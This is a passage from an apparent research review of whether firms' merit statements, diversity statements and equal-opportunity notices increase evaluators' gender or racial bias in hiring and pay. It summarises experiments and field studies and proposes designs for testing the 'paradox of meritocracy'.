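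With 623 managers in two equal groups, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.22 standard deviations in the gap within teams. That is slightly smaller than the 0.28 in Castilla and Benard's third study. The calculation assumes that every team includes both men and women. If many teams don't, the researchers would need more managers. They should also give all managers in an office the same text if the managers are likely to discuss it.

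The firm could protect employees by correcting unfair raises before paying them out, as long as the researchers keep a record of the managers' original decisions. But managers should not expect a stricter check than usual, since that could make them more careful and hide the effect of the statement.

A firm about to introduce merit pay could also test the practice itself. For a year, it could use the new system in some randomly chosen divisions and keep the old one in the rest. In each group, half the managers would read that the company rewards merit and half would read a neutral text. The statement would have to be true under both merit and seniority pay, so the firm could say that it values good performance but not that performance alone decides raises. This statement would be weaker than ServiceOne's, but the firm could measure how much of any change in the gap came from the pay system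 and how much from the statement.

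## Diversity statements and equal-opportunity notices

Promising to reward merit is one way for a firm to claim that it is fair. Many firms also say that they value diversity, and many American job advertisements include a notice that the company is an equal-opportunity employer. Researchers have tested these claims on real employers and job seekers, and on people judging invented firms.

If a firm publishes a diversity statement or equal-opportunity notice and then hires fewer Black applicants, this supports moral licensing only if its recruiters became more biased after reading the text. The text may instead have put off Black job seekers, or the firm may have been biased all along and published it to look better. Outsiders who trust the text may also dismiss complaints from rejected applicants, but that would not be evidence of licensing either.

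Diversity statements are a good way to test for moral credentialing. They usually mention women or minorities, so agreeing with a diversity statement should give managers a stronger moral credential than agreeing with a merit statement, which usually doesn't mention either group.

### Complaints against firms that look fair

*Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on how White people and men judge a firm that has a diversity statement, training programme or award. In one, 66 White men read about a compulsory course for managers called either "Fostering Women's Success" or "Fostering Employee Success". They then saw a list of job applicants, 20 men and 20 women with matching qualifications, and a shortlist of seven men and three women. Compared with the other men, those who had read about the women's course thought the firm treated women more fairly and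 were less inclined to side with women who sued it.

In another experiment, 39 male students studied the pay of ten men and ten women at a firm. On average, the women matched the men in job level, seniority, education and motivation but earned 81 per cent as much. Students who had read about the firm's diversity efforts were less sure that it discriminated, although they remembered the pay difference as well as the other students did.

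The table gives one result from each experiment. The scales run from 1 to 7, except in experiment 3, which uses 1 to 10.

| | People analysed | Sign of diversity | What they judged | With it / without it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 White adults | Statement | Firm is fair to minorities | 4.63 / 4.33 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 66 White men | Training | Would side with women who sued | 2.57 / 3.23 | 0.49 |
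| 3 | 39 White men | Statement and training | Firm discriminates against women | 6.85 / 8.53 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 55 White men | Award | Women's lawsuit is valid | 4.22 / 4.87 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 150 White adults | Statement | Black employee's lawsuit is valid | 4.35 / 4.79 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 53 White managers | Efforts at their own firm | Black employee's complaint is valid | 3.50 / 4.86 | 0.79 |

The two largest experiments found the smallest effects. They all differed in too many ways for this to prove anything, but it is what we would expect if the smaller experiments overestimated the effect.

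The firm's promotion record also affected how fair people thought it was. In experiment 1, some participants saw that the firm had promoted 28 per cent of its White employees and 10 per cent of its minority employees. Others saw that it had promoted 25 per cent of each group. The equal figures raised the fairness rating by 1.37 points, more than four times as much as the diversity statement did. Among people who saw the unequal figures, the statement made no reliable difference (p = .34), so the better evidence that a statement can lead people to overlook visible unfairness comes from experiments 2 and 3.

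Kaiser and her co-authors call the extra trust an "illusion of fairness", citing a study of more than 700 organisations over 30 years in which most diversity programmes had no relation to later racial diversity among managers. The trust would be reasonable if firms with these programmes discriminated less. If the study is right, an outsider can infer little from the existence of a programme, and someone who has seen the biased shortlist should give it even less weight.

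Experiment 6 comes closest to testing whether an employer's good deeds make its managers feel freer to act on bias. The participants, who had all managed people, first listed what their own company did either to increase diversity or to protect the environment. They then read a Black employee's complaint about being denied advancement and imagined it came from their own company. Managers who had listed diversity efforts found the complaint less valid than those who had listed environmental efforts. Environmental efforts are good deeds too, so a general feeling of working for a good company is unlikely to explain the difference. But these managers judged a complaint about someone else's decision and never chose between candidates. They may have thought that a firm with so many diversity efforts was unlikely to have discriminated.

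Later experiments found similar results with other participants. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, a team that partly overlapped with the earlier one, found in *It's fair for us* that women also judged a company fairer to women when it offered diversity training, even if its hiring decisions disadvantaged women. In two more experiments in a 2020 doctoral thesis, *Novel insights on hiring discrimination*, people took a woman's discrimination claim less seriously after reading the firm's diversity statement instead of its mission statement, and the effect was similar for men and women.

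All these participants were observers, and so were the Germans who gave a promoted woman less credit, relative to a man, when her employer was committed to women's advancement. The effect on observers could still matter for hiring and pay, because a manager has less reason to be careful if the people who handle complaints assume that the firm is fair. Kaiser and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions over 35 years, in which judges increasingly deferred to firms' diversity procedures. Discrimination could therefore grow after a firm announces its fairness, even if the announcement doesn't change how managers see themselves.

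### Employers that advertise their support for diversity

Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016), in *Whitened Résumés*, tested whether employers that say they welcome diversity treat minority applicants better. They sent 1,600 résumés for fictional Black and Asian applicants to employers with entry-level vacancies in 16 American metropolitan areas. Some résumés had a first name and activities that revealed the applicant's race. Others were "whitened", as applicants call it, with a less revealing name, less revealing activities, or both. The qualifications were the same in every version.

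| Applicant | Callbacks with racial cues kept | Callbacks with name and activities whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 25.5% |
| Asian | 11.5% | 21% |

Employers whose advertisements expressed support for diversity discriminated no less than other employers. A firm's conduct can therefore fall well short of its statements, but this is not evidence that the statements made its conduct worse. The researchers randomly assigned the résumés, so the difference in callbacks is good evidence of discrimination. But the employers wrote their own advertisements, so the diversity statements were not randomly assigned. Firms with a history of complaints may be more likely to add a statement, and so may firms that sincerely want to improve.

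The study is also less precise about the statements than about discrimination in general. Each cell of the table had about 200 résumés. If half of them went to employers with a diversity statement, the estimated difference in discrimination between employers with and without one has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even with Black and Asian applicants combined. The callback gap for the whole sample was about 12.5 points. Employers with statements could therefore have discriminated noticeably more or less than the others without the study detecting it.

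A diversity statement can harm applicants even if it has no effect on recruiters. In a separate laboratory study, Kang and her co-authors asked minority job seekers to prepare résumés for different vacancies, and the job seekers whitened their résumés less when the employer seemed to value diversity. If, for example, 60 per cent of Black applicants whitened their résumés for an ordinary employer but only 30 per cent did so for one that praised diversity, the callback rates above would give them an average chance of a callback of 19.3 per cent at the first employer and about 14.7 per cent at the second. An analyst who compared the two employers' records might conclude that the statement had made recruiters more biased, when only the applicants had changed their behaviour.

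### How job seekers read the notice

The equal-opportunity notice is usually a single standard sentence at the end of a job advertisement. In *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?*, Leibbrandt and List (2025) included the notice in some advertisements across ten American cities, left it out of others, and recorded which of more than 2,000 job seekers applied. The notice did not make racial minorities more willing to apply, and in some cities it discouraged them.

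The researchers had drawn a stronger conclusion in a 2018 working paper on the same experiment. They reported that the notice reduced minority applications overall, particularly among educated people and in cities with a White majority. In a survey for that paper, minority respondents suspected that a firm with such a notice wanted to hire them as tokens to make itself look fair.

It is safer to conclude that the notice did not encourage applications than that it discouraged them. If researchers test ten cities separately and the notice has no effect in any of them, there is still about a 22 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall in applications. The lack of encouragement is useful evidence, because employers use the notice partly to attract a wider range of applicants. Job seekers may be too used to the notice to learn much from it about a particular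 firm.

More specific messages have worked better. Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Workplace Diversity*, found that a Fortune 500 company attracted more minority applicants when its recruiting materials showed an explicit interest in employee diversity. Chicago Booth's *Advertising Measurable Hiring Goals Attracts a More Diverse Pipeline* describes an experiment with almost 5,600 potential candidates. Half saw a job description with a vague diversity statement, and the rest also saw a promise to hire at least one woman or member of a racial minority for every White man. Women and minorities were more likely to apply when they saw the promise, perhaps because outsiders can more easily check whether a company meets a numerical goal than whether it values diversity.

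Trust is a plausible explanation for these differences, but some of the research on it is shaky. An influential 2008 study found that signs of fairness increased trust in a company among Black people but not among White people. The entry *Social identity contingencies* in FORRT's atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat this result, which failed.

None of these experiments measured whether recruiters became more biased, but they show why a firm can't test for licensing by comparing the people it hired before and after it published a claim. If the claim puts off strong Black applicants, even a fair recruiter will hire fewer of them. If it attracts many new applicants, the share who get a job may fall even though the recruiter judges them the same way as before. To rule out these effects, researchers must hold the applicants constant and vary what the evaluator reads.

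### Evaluators who read the claim before choosing

In *The Presence of Diversity Initiatives Leads to Increased Pro-White Hiring Decisions*, Hachem and Dover (2024) used three experiments with 3,664 participants to test whether diversity initiatives affect hiring decisions. Dolan (2025) describes the design in *Diversity initiatives trigger pro-White hiring bias in conservatives, study reveals*. Participants imagined hiring a sales manager for a Silicon Valley firm that valued either a "diverse workforce" or a "unique workforce". They then rated and ranked four candidates, including a White man and a Black man with equally good qualifications.

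In the first experiment, with more than 800 White participants, conservatives ranked the White candidate higher than liberals did when the firm praised diversity, but not when it praised uniqueness. The pattern among White participants was similar in the other two experiments. Among Black participants it was reversed, with conservatives favouring the White candidate more when the firm did not mention diversity.

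This is the most direct evidence that a firm's claim can make some evaluators more biased in hiring. But liberals shifted the other way and favoured the Black candidate. If a firm had equal numbers of liberal and conservative managers, and both groups shifted equally, the average preference would not change, but a Black applicant's chances would depend more on who read the application.

Licensing might explain the conservatives' shift if they already preferred the White candidate and the firm's commitment made that preference feel more acceptable. It explains the liberals' shift less easily, because most people don't need an excuse to choose a well-qualified Black candidate. Managers also learn from a diversity statement whom the firm would like to hire. Liberals may have gone along with the firm's wishes, and conservatives may have resisted them.

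Hachem and Dover prefer a threat-based explanation, in which conservatives see the message as a challenge to the existing order and respond by favouring the White candidate. *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood* (Kaiser, Dover and colleagues, 2021) gives this some support. White Americans who read about a firm's diversity initiatives were more likely to think that it valued White people less than Black people, and to blame anti-White bias when a White man missed a promotion. This held even when White employees clearly had the advantage at the firm.

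If threat is the cause, the result has little bearing on merit statements, which don't suggest that a firm wants fewer White men. Conservatives might even find a merit statement reassuring. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third version of the firm that promises to reward performance alone. If licensing is the cause, conservatives should again favour the White candidate more than they do at the "unique workforce" firm, but threat gives no reason to expect this. The researchers could already detect shifting criteria because participants ranked the importance of education, experience, résumé ratings and interview ratings, some of which favoured the White candidate and others the Black one (*Supplementary Outcomes and Analyses*).

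The thesis *Novel insights on hiring discrimination* provides stronger support for licensing. It includes three studies of employers that highlight the success of their diversity policies. Such policies led employees to see themselves as more moral, and employees who saw themselves this way discriminated more when the situation offered a respectable excuse. Castilla and Benard did not measure this kind of self-perception in their bonus experiments.

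The support is still indirect in two ways. First, a policy can affect how people see themselves, and self-image can be related to discrimination, without the policy causing much discrimination. People who think highly of their own morality may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they prefer. Second, the policies in these studies had succeeded. Evidence of success may suggest that minority candidates no longer need special attention, whereas a merit statement usually reports no results.

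*Moral Policies* (2015), a conference abstract, reports a smaller experiment in which 115 participants judged candidates at an organisation with or without a policy against discrimination. Some also read that the workplace was hostile, which gave them a respectable reason to avoid hiring a Black candidate. The policy increased the prejudice they expressed when they had this excuse. It had no effect on whether participants chose the White candidate or an equally qualified Black one.

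That null result is weak evidence against licensing, because an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a change of about 26 percentage points or more in the share choosing the White candidate. But it is a reason not to treat ratings, which most of the experiments on moral credentials used, as equivalent to hiring decisions.

Evaluators can also use an unfair rule because they believe it is fair. In *Insidious procedures*, participants examined a company's personnel procedures after learning that it had won either a diversity award or an unrelated one. The diversity award made a biased procedure seem fairer towards minorities, and White participants became more willing to use it. Deciding whether to use a procedure is closer to a manager's decision than judging a complaint is. But participants may have trusted the procedure because a seemingly fair company had chosen it, without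 feeling any better about themselves.

A firm's support for diversity may also help people suppress prejudice, as the justification-suppression model allows. *A Suppression Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening* measured people's prejudice and how welcoming their current employers were to diversity. More prejudiced people said they were less likely to invite Dutch-Moroccan applicants to an interview, but only if they were under time pressure or worked somewhere relatively unfriendly to diversity. Licensing predicts the opposite, although employers that welcome diversity may differ from others in many ways. A second study, with 255 participants, did not reproduce the pattern.

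## Whether evaluators still hold a bias that a claim could release

A merit statement can only release a bias that evaluators already have. Castilla and Benard thought this condition was easy to meet, but they published their experiments in 2010. The bias evaluators show before hearing any claim of fairness may have faded or reversed since then. If so, a merit statement could have no effect today, or the opposite effect, even if the original result was sound.

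### Managers who think discrimination is over

The best evidence that managers still have such a bias comes from British vets. Women made up 5 per cent of the profession in 1960 and more than half of it by 2017. For *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists* (2020), Begeny, Ryan and colleagues worked with the British Veterinary Association to write a performance review of a junior vet with a mixed record. They told managers that the review was real. Of the 254 people in the analysis, 122 read about "Mark" and 132 read the same review about "Elizabeth".

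The managers rated the vet's competence and likely standing among colleagues, suggested a salary, and said how large a pay rise they would give if the vet asked for one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that discrimination against women in the profession was no longer a problem. About 45 per cent agreed and 41 per cent disagreed.

The table shows how much better Mark did than Elizabeth. The outer columns are the model's estimates for managers one standard deviation below and above the average on this belief.

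| Mark's lead | Thinks women still face discrimination | Average belief | Thinks discrimination is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1–7) | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Standing among colleagues (1–7) | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Suggested salary | −£303 | £1,131 | £2,564 |
| Pay rise (1–7) | −0.55 | −0.02 | 0.52 |

In every row, Mark's lead was significantly larger among managers who were surer that discrimination was over. The first three leads in the right-hand column are also significant on their own. Men were more likely than women to think discrimination was over, but Begeny and his co-authors found no sign that male managers were more biased than female ones.

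In their abstract, the researchers report the £2,564 as a pay gap of 8 per cent without saying that it applies only to managers well above the average on this belief. At the average belief, the gap was £1,131, or about 3.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from £20 in Elizabeth's favour to £2,281 in Mark's. The researchers also point out that 8 per cent closely matches the real pay gap among junior vets, but the match is less impressive because the figure describes only some of the managers.

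The pay-rise question is the closest match to the bonus decisions at ServiceOne. Managers with average beliefs about whether discrimination persists treated Mark and Elizabeth alike. Of the managers on either side of that average, one group favoured Mark and the other Elizabeth, each by about half a point. Neither preference is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is (p = .01). Begeny and colleagues conclude that people who think discrimination is over are the "key drivers" of bias. That fits the salary figures, but the answers about pay rises look more like two groups of managers with opposite preferences.

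### A belief that nobody assigned

If believing that discrimination is over makes managers biased, a merit statement could do harm by encouraging that belief. But the researchers measured the belief and did not try to change it, so managers who held it may also have differed from the others in their politics or their attitude to women.

The questions make this problem worse. Begeny and his co-authors adapted them from earlier research on "modern sexism", in which psychologists treat denying discrimination as a sign of prejudice. The result may therefore mean that managers who were more sexist gave the woman less, whether or not they felt their profession was fair.

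The order of the questions may also have affected the beliefs managers reported. They stated their belief about discrimination after judging the vet, because asking first might have put them on their guard. Someone who had just marked Elizabeth down could then have justified it by saying that women no longer face discrimination. The researchers reply that the average belief was about the same among managers who read about Mark (4.15) and about Elizabeth (3.99). But the averages could also be similar if managers who had rated Elizabeth harshly became surer that discrimination was over, while those who had rated her generously became less sure.

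Begeny and his co-authors distinguish "naïve deniers", who see many women in the profession and sincerely conclude that the problem is solved, from "motivated deniers", who use that conclusion to defend an attitude they already hold. A merit statement might mislead a naïve denier, who could become more careful after seeing evidence of discrimination. It would only give a motivated denier another excuse for their existing attitude.

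A merit statement might not change the belief much, even if the belief were the whole cause. In the model, Mark's lead in salary grows by £935 for each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that discrimination is over. ServiceOne's merit statement raised readers' ratings of the company as meritocratic by about half a point, also on a seven-point scale. If a statement changed the vets' belief by as much, the salary gap would grow by about £450, or 1.4 per cent of salary. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so researchers would need about 12,000 managers, each judging only one vet, to detect it reliably.

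A study of real promotions had a similar result to the vet experiment. Régner and colleagues (2019), cited by Begeny and colleagues, studied French committees that promote scientists to elite research posts. Some committees held implicit gender biases, which are automatic associations that people may not endorse. These committees promoted fewer women when they believed discrimination against women in science was over.

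The paradox requires this combination of a starting bias and a reason not to watch for it. But the committees' beliefs were not experimentally assigned either, and real candidates differ in more than their sex. Committees in fields with few senior women might both promote fewer women and hold different views about discrimination.

An experiment could vary the belief by giving managers different but accurate facts. Before reading about Mark or Elizabeth, one group would see figures on the growing number of women in the profession, and a second would see figures on its pay gap. If the first group favoured Mark more than the second did, the belief would be a likely cause, although the pay figures might also make the second group overcorrect. A third group that saw neither set of figures would help separate the two effects.

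### The laboratory-manager experiment and its re-run

Scientists used to be a standard example of evaluators with a starting bias. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues asked 127 science professors at research-intensive American universities to judge a student applying to manage a laboratory. The applications were identical except that 63 professors saw a man's name and 64 saw a woman's. The professors rated the man as more competent and more hireable, chose a higher starting salary for him and offered him more mentoring. As in the vet experiment, the bias was strongest among those who thought discrimination against women was over.

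Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the original materials for *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, a registered replication. They recruited professors from across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The experiments had over 1,100 participants in all, according to *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, a blog post by Lee Jussim, a psychologist on the team. The professors consistently favoured the woman, although by less than the original group had favoured the man.

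The re-run deserves more weight because it was larger. An experiment with 127 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, while one with 1,100 can detect differences as small as about 0.17. Because both experiments used identical materials, some explanations for the reversal can also be ruled out. For example, if the man's name had sounded more impressive, it should have helped him again.

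The original result may have been a fluke, or professors' attitudes may have changed since. Professors may also have recognised a famous experiment and favoured the woman to avoid looking sexist, as Tierney and colleagues suspected of some participants in their police chief study. The paradox could still occur under this last explanation, because a professor who favours the woman only for appearances may still have the older bias, and a merit statement could release it.

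Most similar experiments on academic jobs agree with the re-run. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, list seven in which professors judged identical records under a man's or a woman's name for permanent posts. In six, with about 6,600 participants in total, professors preferred the woman. The exception, from 1999, had 238 participants. The preference was not always large. In a 2023 experiment that Jussim also lists, professors rated women 0.19 standard deviations higher than men on whether to interview them and 0.13 higher on qualifications.

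Ceci and Williams ran one of the six experiments and argue against what they call the dominant view of gender bias in science. But other teams in the United States and Europe ran the rest, and one of those teams had predicted that men would have the advantage. There are exceptions outside the seven, such as an experiment on postdoctoral posts, listed by Jussim, in which physics professors favoured men and biology professors had no preference.

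Ceci and Williams also cite records of real hiring, which are harder to interpret. Women made up 26 per cent of applicants for biology posts at American research universities and received 34 per cent of the offers. Universities may have favoured women, or the women who applied may have been stronger candidates. Women earned 45 per cent of biology doctorates, so many did not apply, perhaps especially those with weaker records.

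### Callbacks from real employers

Professors are an unusual group of evaluators, and participants in a survey experiment may suspect its purpose. Researchers avoid both problems by sending fictional applications to ordinary employers and counting the replies.

In 2023, Schaerer and colleagues combined 85 of these field experiments, which ran from 1976 to 2020 and covered over 360,000 job applications. According to Jussim's summary in *No Evidence for Workplace Sex Discrimination*, men were 9 per cent less likely than equally qualified women to get a callback. In jobs that people associate with women, men were 25 per cent less likely, so if 20 in every 100 women got a callback, 15 in every 100 men would. There was no significant difference in jobs associated with men or with neither sex.

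The results also changed over time, from a slight disadvantage for women in experiments before 2009 to a slight advantage afterwards. The average difference over 44 years could therefore be close to zero even if employers had favoured men for engineering jobs in the 1980s and women in the 2010s.

Schaerer and his co-authors planned their analysis in advance and paid a panel of critics, including experts on gender, to look for faults in it. They also asked 499 members of the public and 312 academics to guess the results. For 2009 to 2020, the academics guessed that men were twice as likely as women to get a callback, and the public guessed three times as likely. Academics who had published on gender guessed no more accurately than the other academics. Researchers who assume that their evaluators favour men, without checking, could be overestimating bias in the same way.

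The title of Jussim's post goes further than the results he describes. A 25 per cent lower callback rate for men is sex discrimination, although not the kind most people expected. He also says the experiments don't cover final hiring decisions, promotions or salaries. Employers who invite a woman to an interview can still offer her less than they would offer a man.

The turning point around 2009 makes any modern repeat of the bonus experiments harder to interpret. If Castilla and Benard's participants had a starting bias that business students no longer share, an accurate repeat would find no paradox even if the original result was correct. But defenders of the theory could then dismiss any failed repeat by saying that the new evaluators were unbiased. To prevent this, researchers should state before collecting data how they will measure starting bias and how large it must be for the paradox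 to appear.

### Hiring and pay may differ

Most of the evidence that bias against women has faded is about hiring, but Castilla and Benard found the paradox in bonuses. Ceci, Kahn and Williams (2023), who had disagreed about gender bias for years, spent five years reviewing the evidence together for *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*. They concluded that women have an advantage in academic hiring but face bias in salaries and teaching ratings, which is a reason to consider hiring and pay separately.

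Ceci and Williams put the gender salary gap at 3.6 per cent after controlling for rank, age, discipline and other differences, compared with the 18 per cent that salary surveys usually report. Controlling for rank can hide discrimination if bias affects who becomes a full professor. But women could also earn less for reasons the controls miss, such as having fewer outside job offers. The gap therefore measures bias less directly than an experiment does.

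Records from the service company Castilla studied show a similar contrast. Promotions did not reliably differ between men and women, but women received smaller raises than men with the same scores. The British managers who thought discrimination was over also suggested a lower salary for Elizabeth. Bias may last longer in pay because it is less visible there, as Castilla has argued.

The evidence that bias differs between hiring and pay compares hiring experiments mostly with pay records. The laboratory-manager materials allow a fairer comparison because they include both decisions, and Honeycutt and his co-authors found no bias against the woman in either. But the professors were setting a starting salary for a new hire, not dividing a bonus pool between two employees.

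### Opposite biases that cancel out

Evaluators can be biased even when the average gap between men and women is near zero. Suppose half the managers in a firm give a man $40 more than an equally good woman, and the other half give her $40 more. If a merit statement makes all of them trust their own judgement and increases each preference by half, the gaps grow to $60 in each direction. The average stays at zero, so the usual test, which looks for an interaction between the statement and gender, would miss the increase in every manager's bias.

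The British managers' answers about pay rises are consistent with this pattern, as is Hachem and Dover's finding that conservatives and liberals reacted in opposite ways to a firm that praised diversity. Researchers can look for the pattern by comparing how much the gap varies between managers, as well as the average gap. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap would rise from $40 to $60. Castilla and Benard's participants each set a bonus for both Michael and Patricia, so their data would allow this comparison.

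Measuring each manager's starting bias separately would be better still. Managers could divide a bonus pool in one session with no statement about merit, then divide another between different employees a few weeks later, after reading either a merit statement or a neutral text. Researchers could then see whether the merit statement enlarges the preference each manager showed in the first session. One decision is a noisy measure of a preference, so each session should include several pairs of employees.

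### What happens to a preference for women

If evaluators now tend to favour women, both psychological explanations of the paradox can predict that a merit statement will increase women's advantage. But the prediction depends on why evaluators favour women, as the table shows.

| Why the evaluator favours the woman | How a merit statement could act | Her advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Expects women to do this job better | Raises confidence in that belief | Grows |
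| Wants to hire more women but worries about being unfair to men | Gives a credential for fairness | Grows |
| Suspects that others have underrated her | Suggests that her rating is fair | Shrinks |
| Fears that choosing a man will look sexist | Gives a credential for fairness | Shrinks |

The experiments so far provide a little support for both outcomes. At ServiceOne, the discretion group favoured Patricia and the merit group favoured Michael. That fits the last two rows, although the discretion text may have created the preference for Patricia. In the police chief study, men who had answered questions about their own objectivity rated the woman higher, which fits the first row, but answering those questions is different from reading an employer's promise.

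If the meritocracy statement shrank women's advantage until bonuses were equal, the outcome would be fairer than before, even though the interaction between the statement and being male would be positive. Castilla and Benard's account holds only if the man receives a larger bonus than the woman when the statement is present.

The political climate may change which of these reasons applies. Since President Trump's order of January 2025, American managers may worry more about being accused of favouring women and less about being accused of favouring men. A manager who wants to hire a woman would then have more use for a credential. Experiments from the 2010s can't show how managers behave under this pressure.

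### Race, age and national origin

Managers who have no bias against women may still be biased against other groups, so results on gender can't show whether a merit statement would harm Black, older or foreign-born employees.

The most recent evidence on race comes from universities, and the results resemble those for gender. *Is Academia Biased Against White Men?* (Stewart-Williams, 2026) describes a study by the political scientist Scott Desposato, who followed more than 400 doctoral students entering the political science job market in 2023. By the following autumn, women and candidates from underrepresented minorities were considerably more likely than other men to have a tenure-track post. The difference remained after Desposato controlled for publications, subfield, programme rank and whether the candidate had finished the doctorate. But he studied real candidates, who may have differed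 in other ways, such as how many jobs they applied for or how well they interviewed.

Stewart-Williams's *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It* also discusses an experiment by Wu and Dasgupta in which science professors favoured Black candidates and women, with the caveat that the result may not apply today or in places with weaker norms in favour of diversity. Stewart-Williams guesses that the preference has survived changes in government rules because professors' values probably have not changed. Testing that guess would require new data.

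Outside universities, the evidence on race looks very different. In the experiment on "whitened" résumés published in 2016, Black applicants got callbacks less than half as often when their résumés revealed their race. This gap was much larger than the one between men and women in the 85 field experiments. Participants in Lindner and colleagues' study preferred younger applicants for a job associated with youth. At the service company Castilla studied, employees born abroad had the largest gap in yearly salary growth before 2004.

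These results are between 10 and 30 years old, and only the résumé experiment tested real employers' decisions with matched applicants. They still suggest that the paradox is more likely to appear with race, age or national origin than with gender, because evaluators seem more likely to hold biases there that a merit statement could release. Castilla and Benard's materials would need few changes to test this. The employees could have equal scores and differ only in name, age or country of birth.
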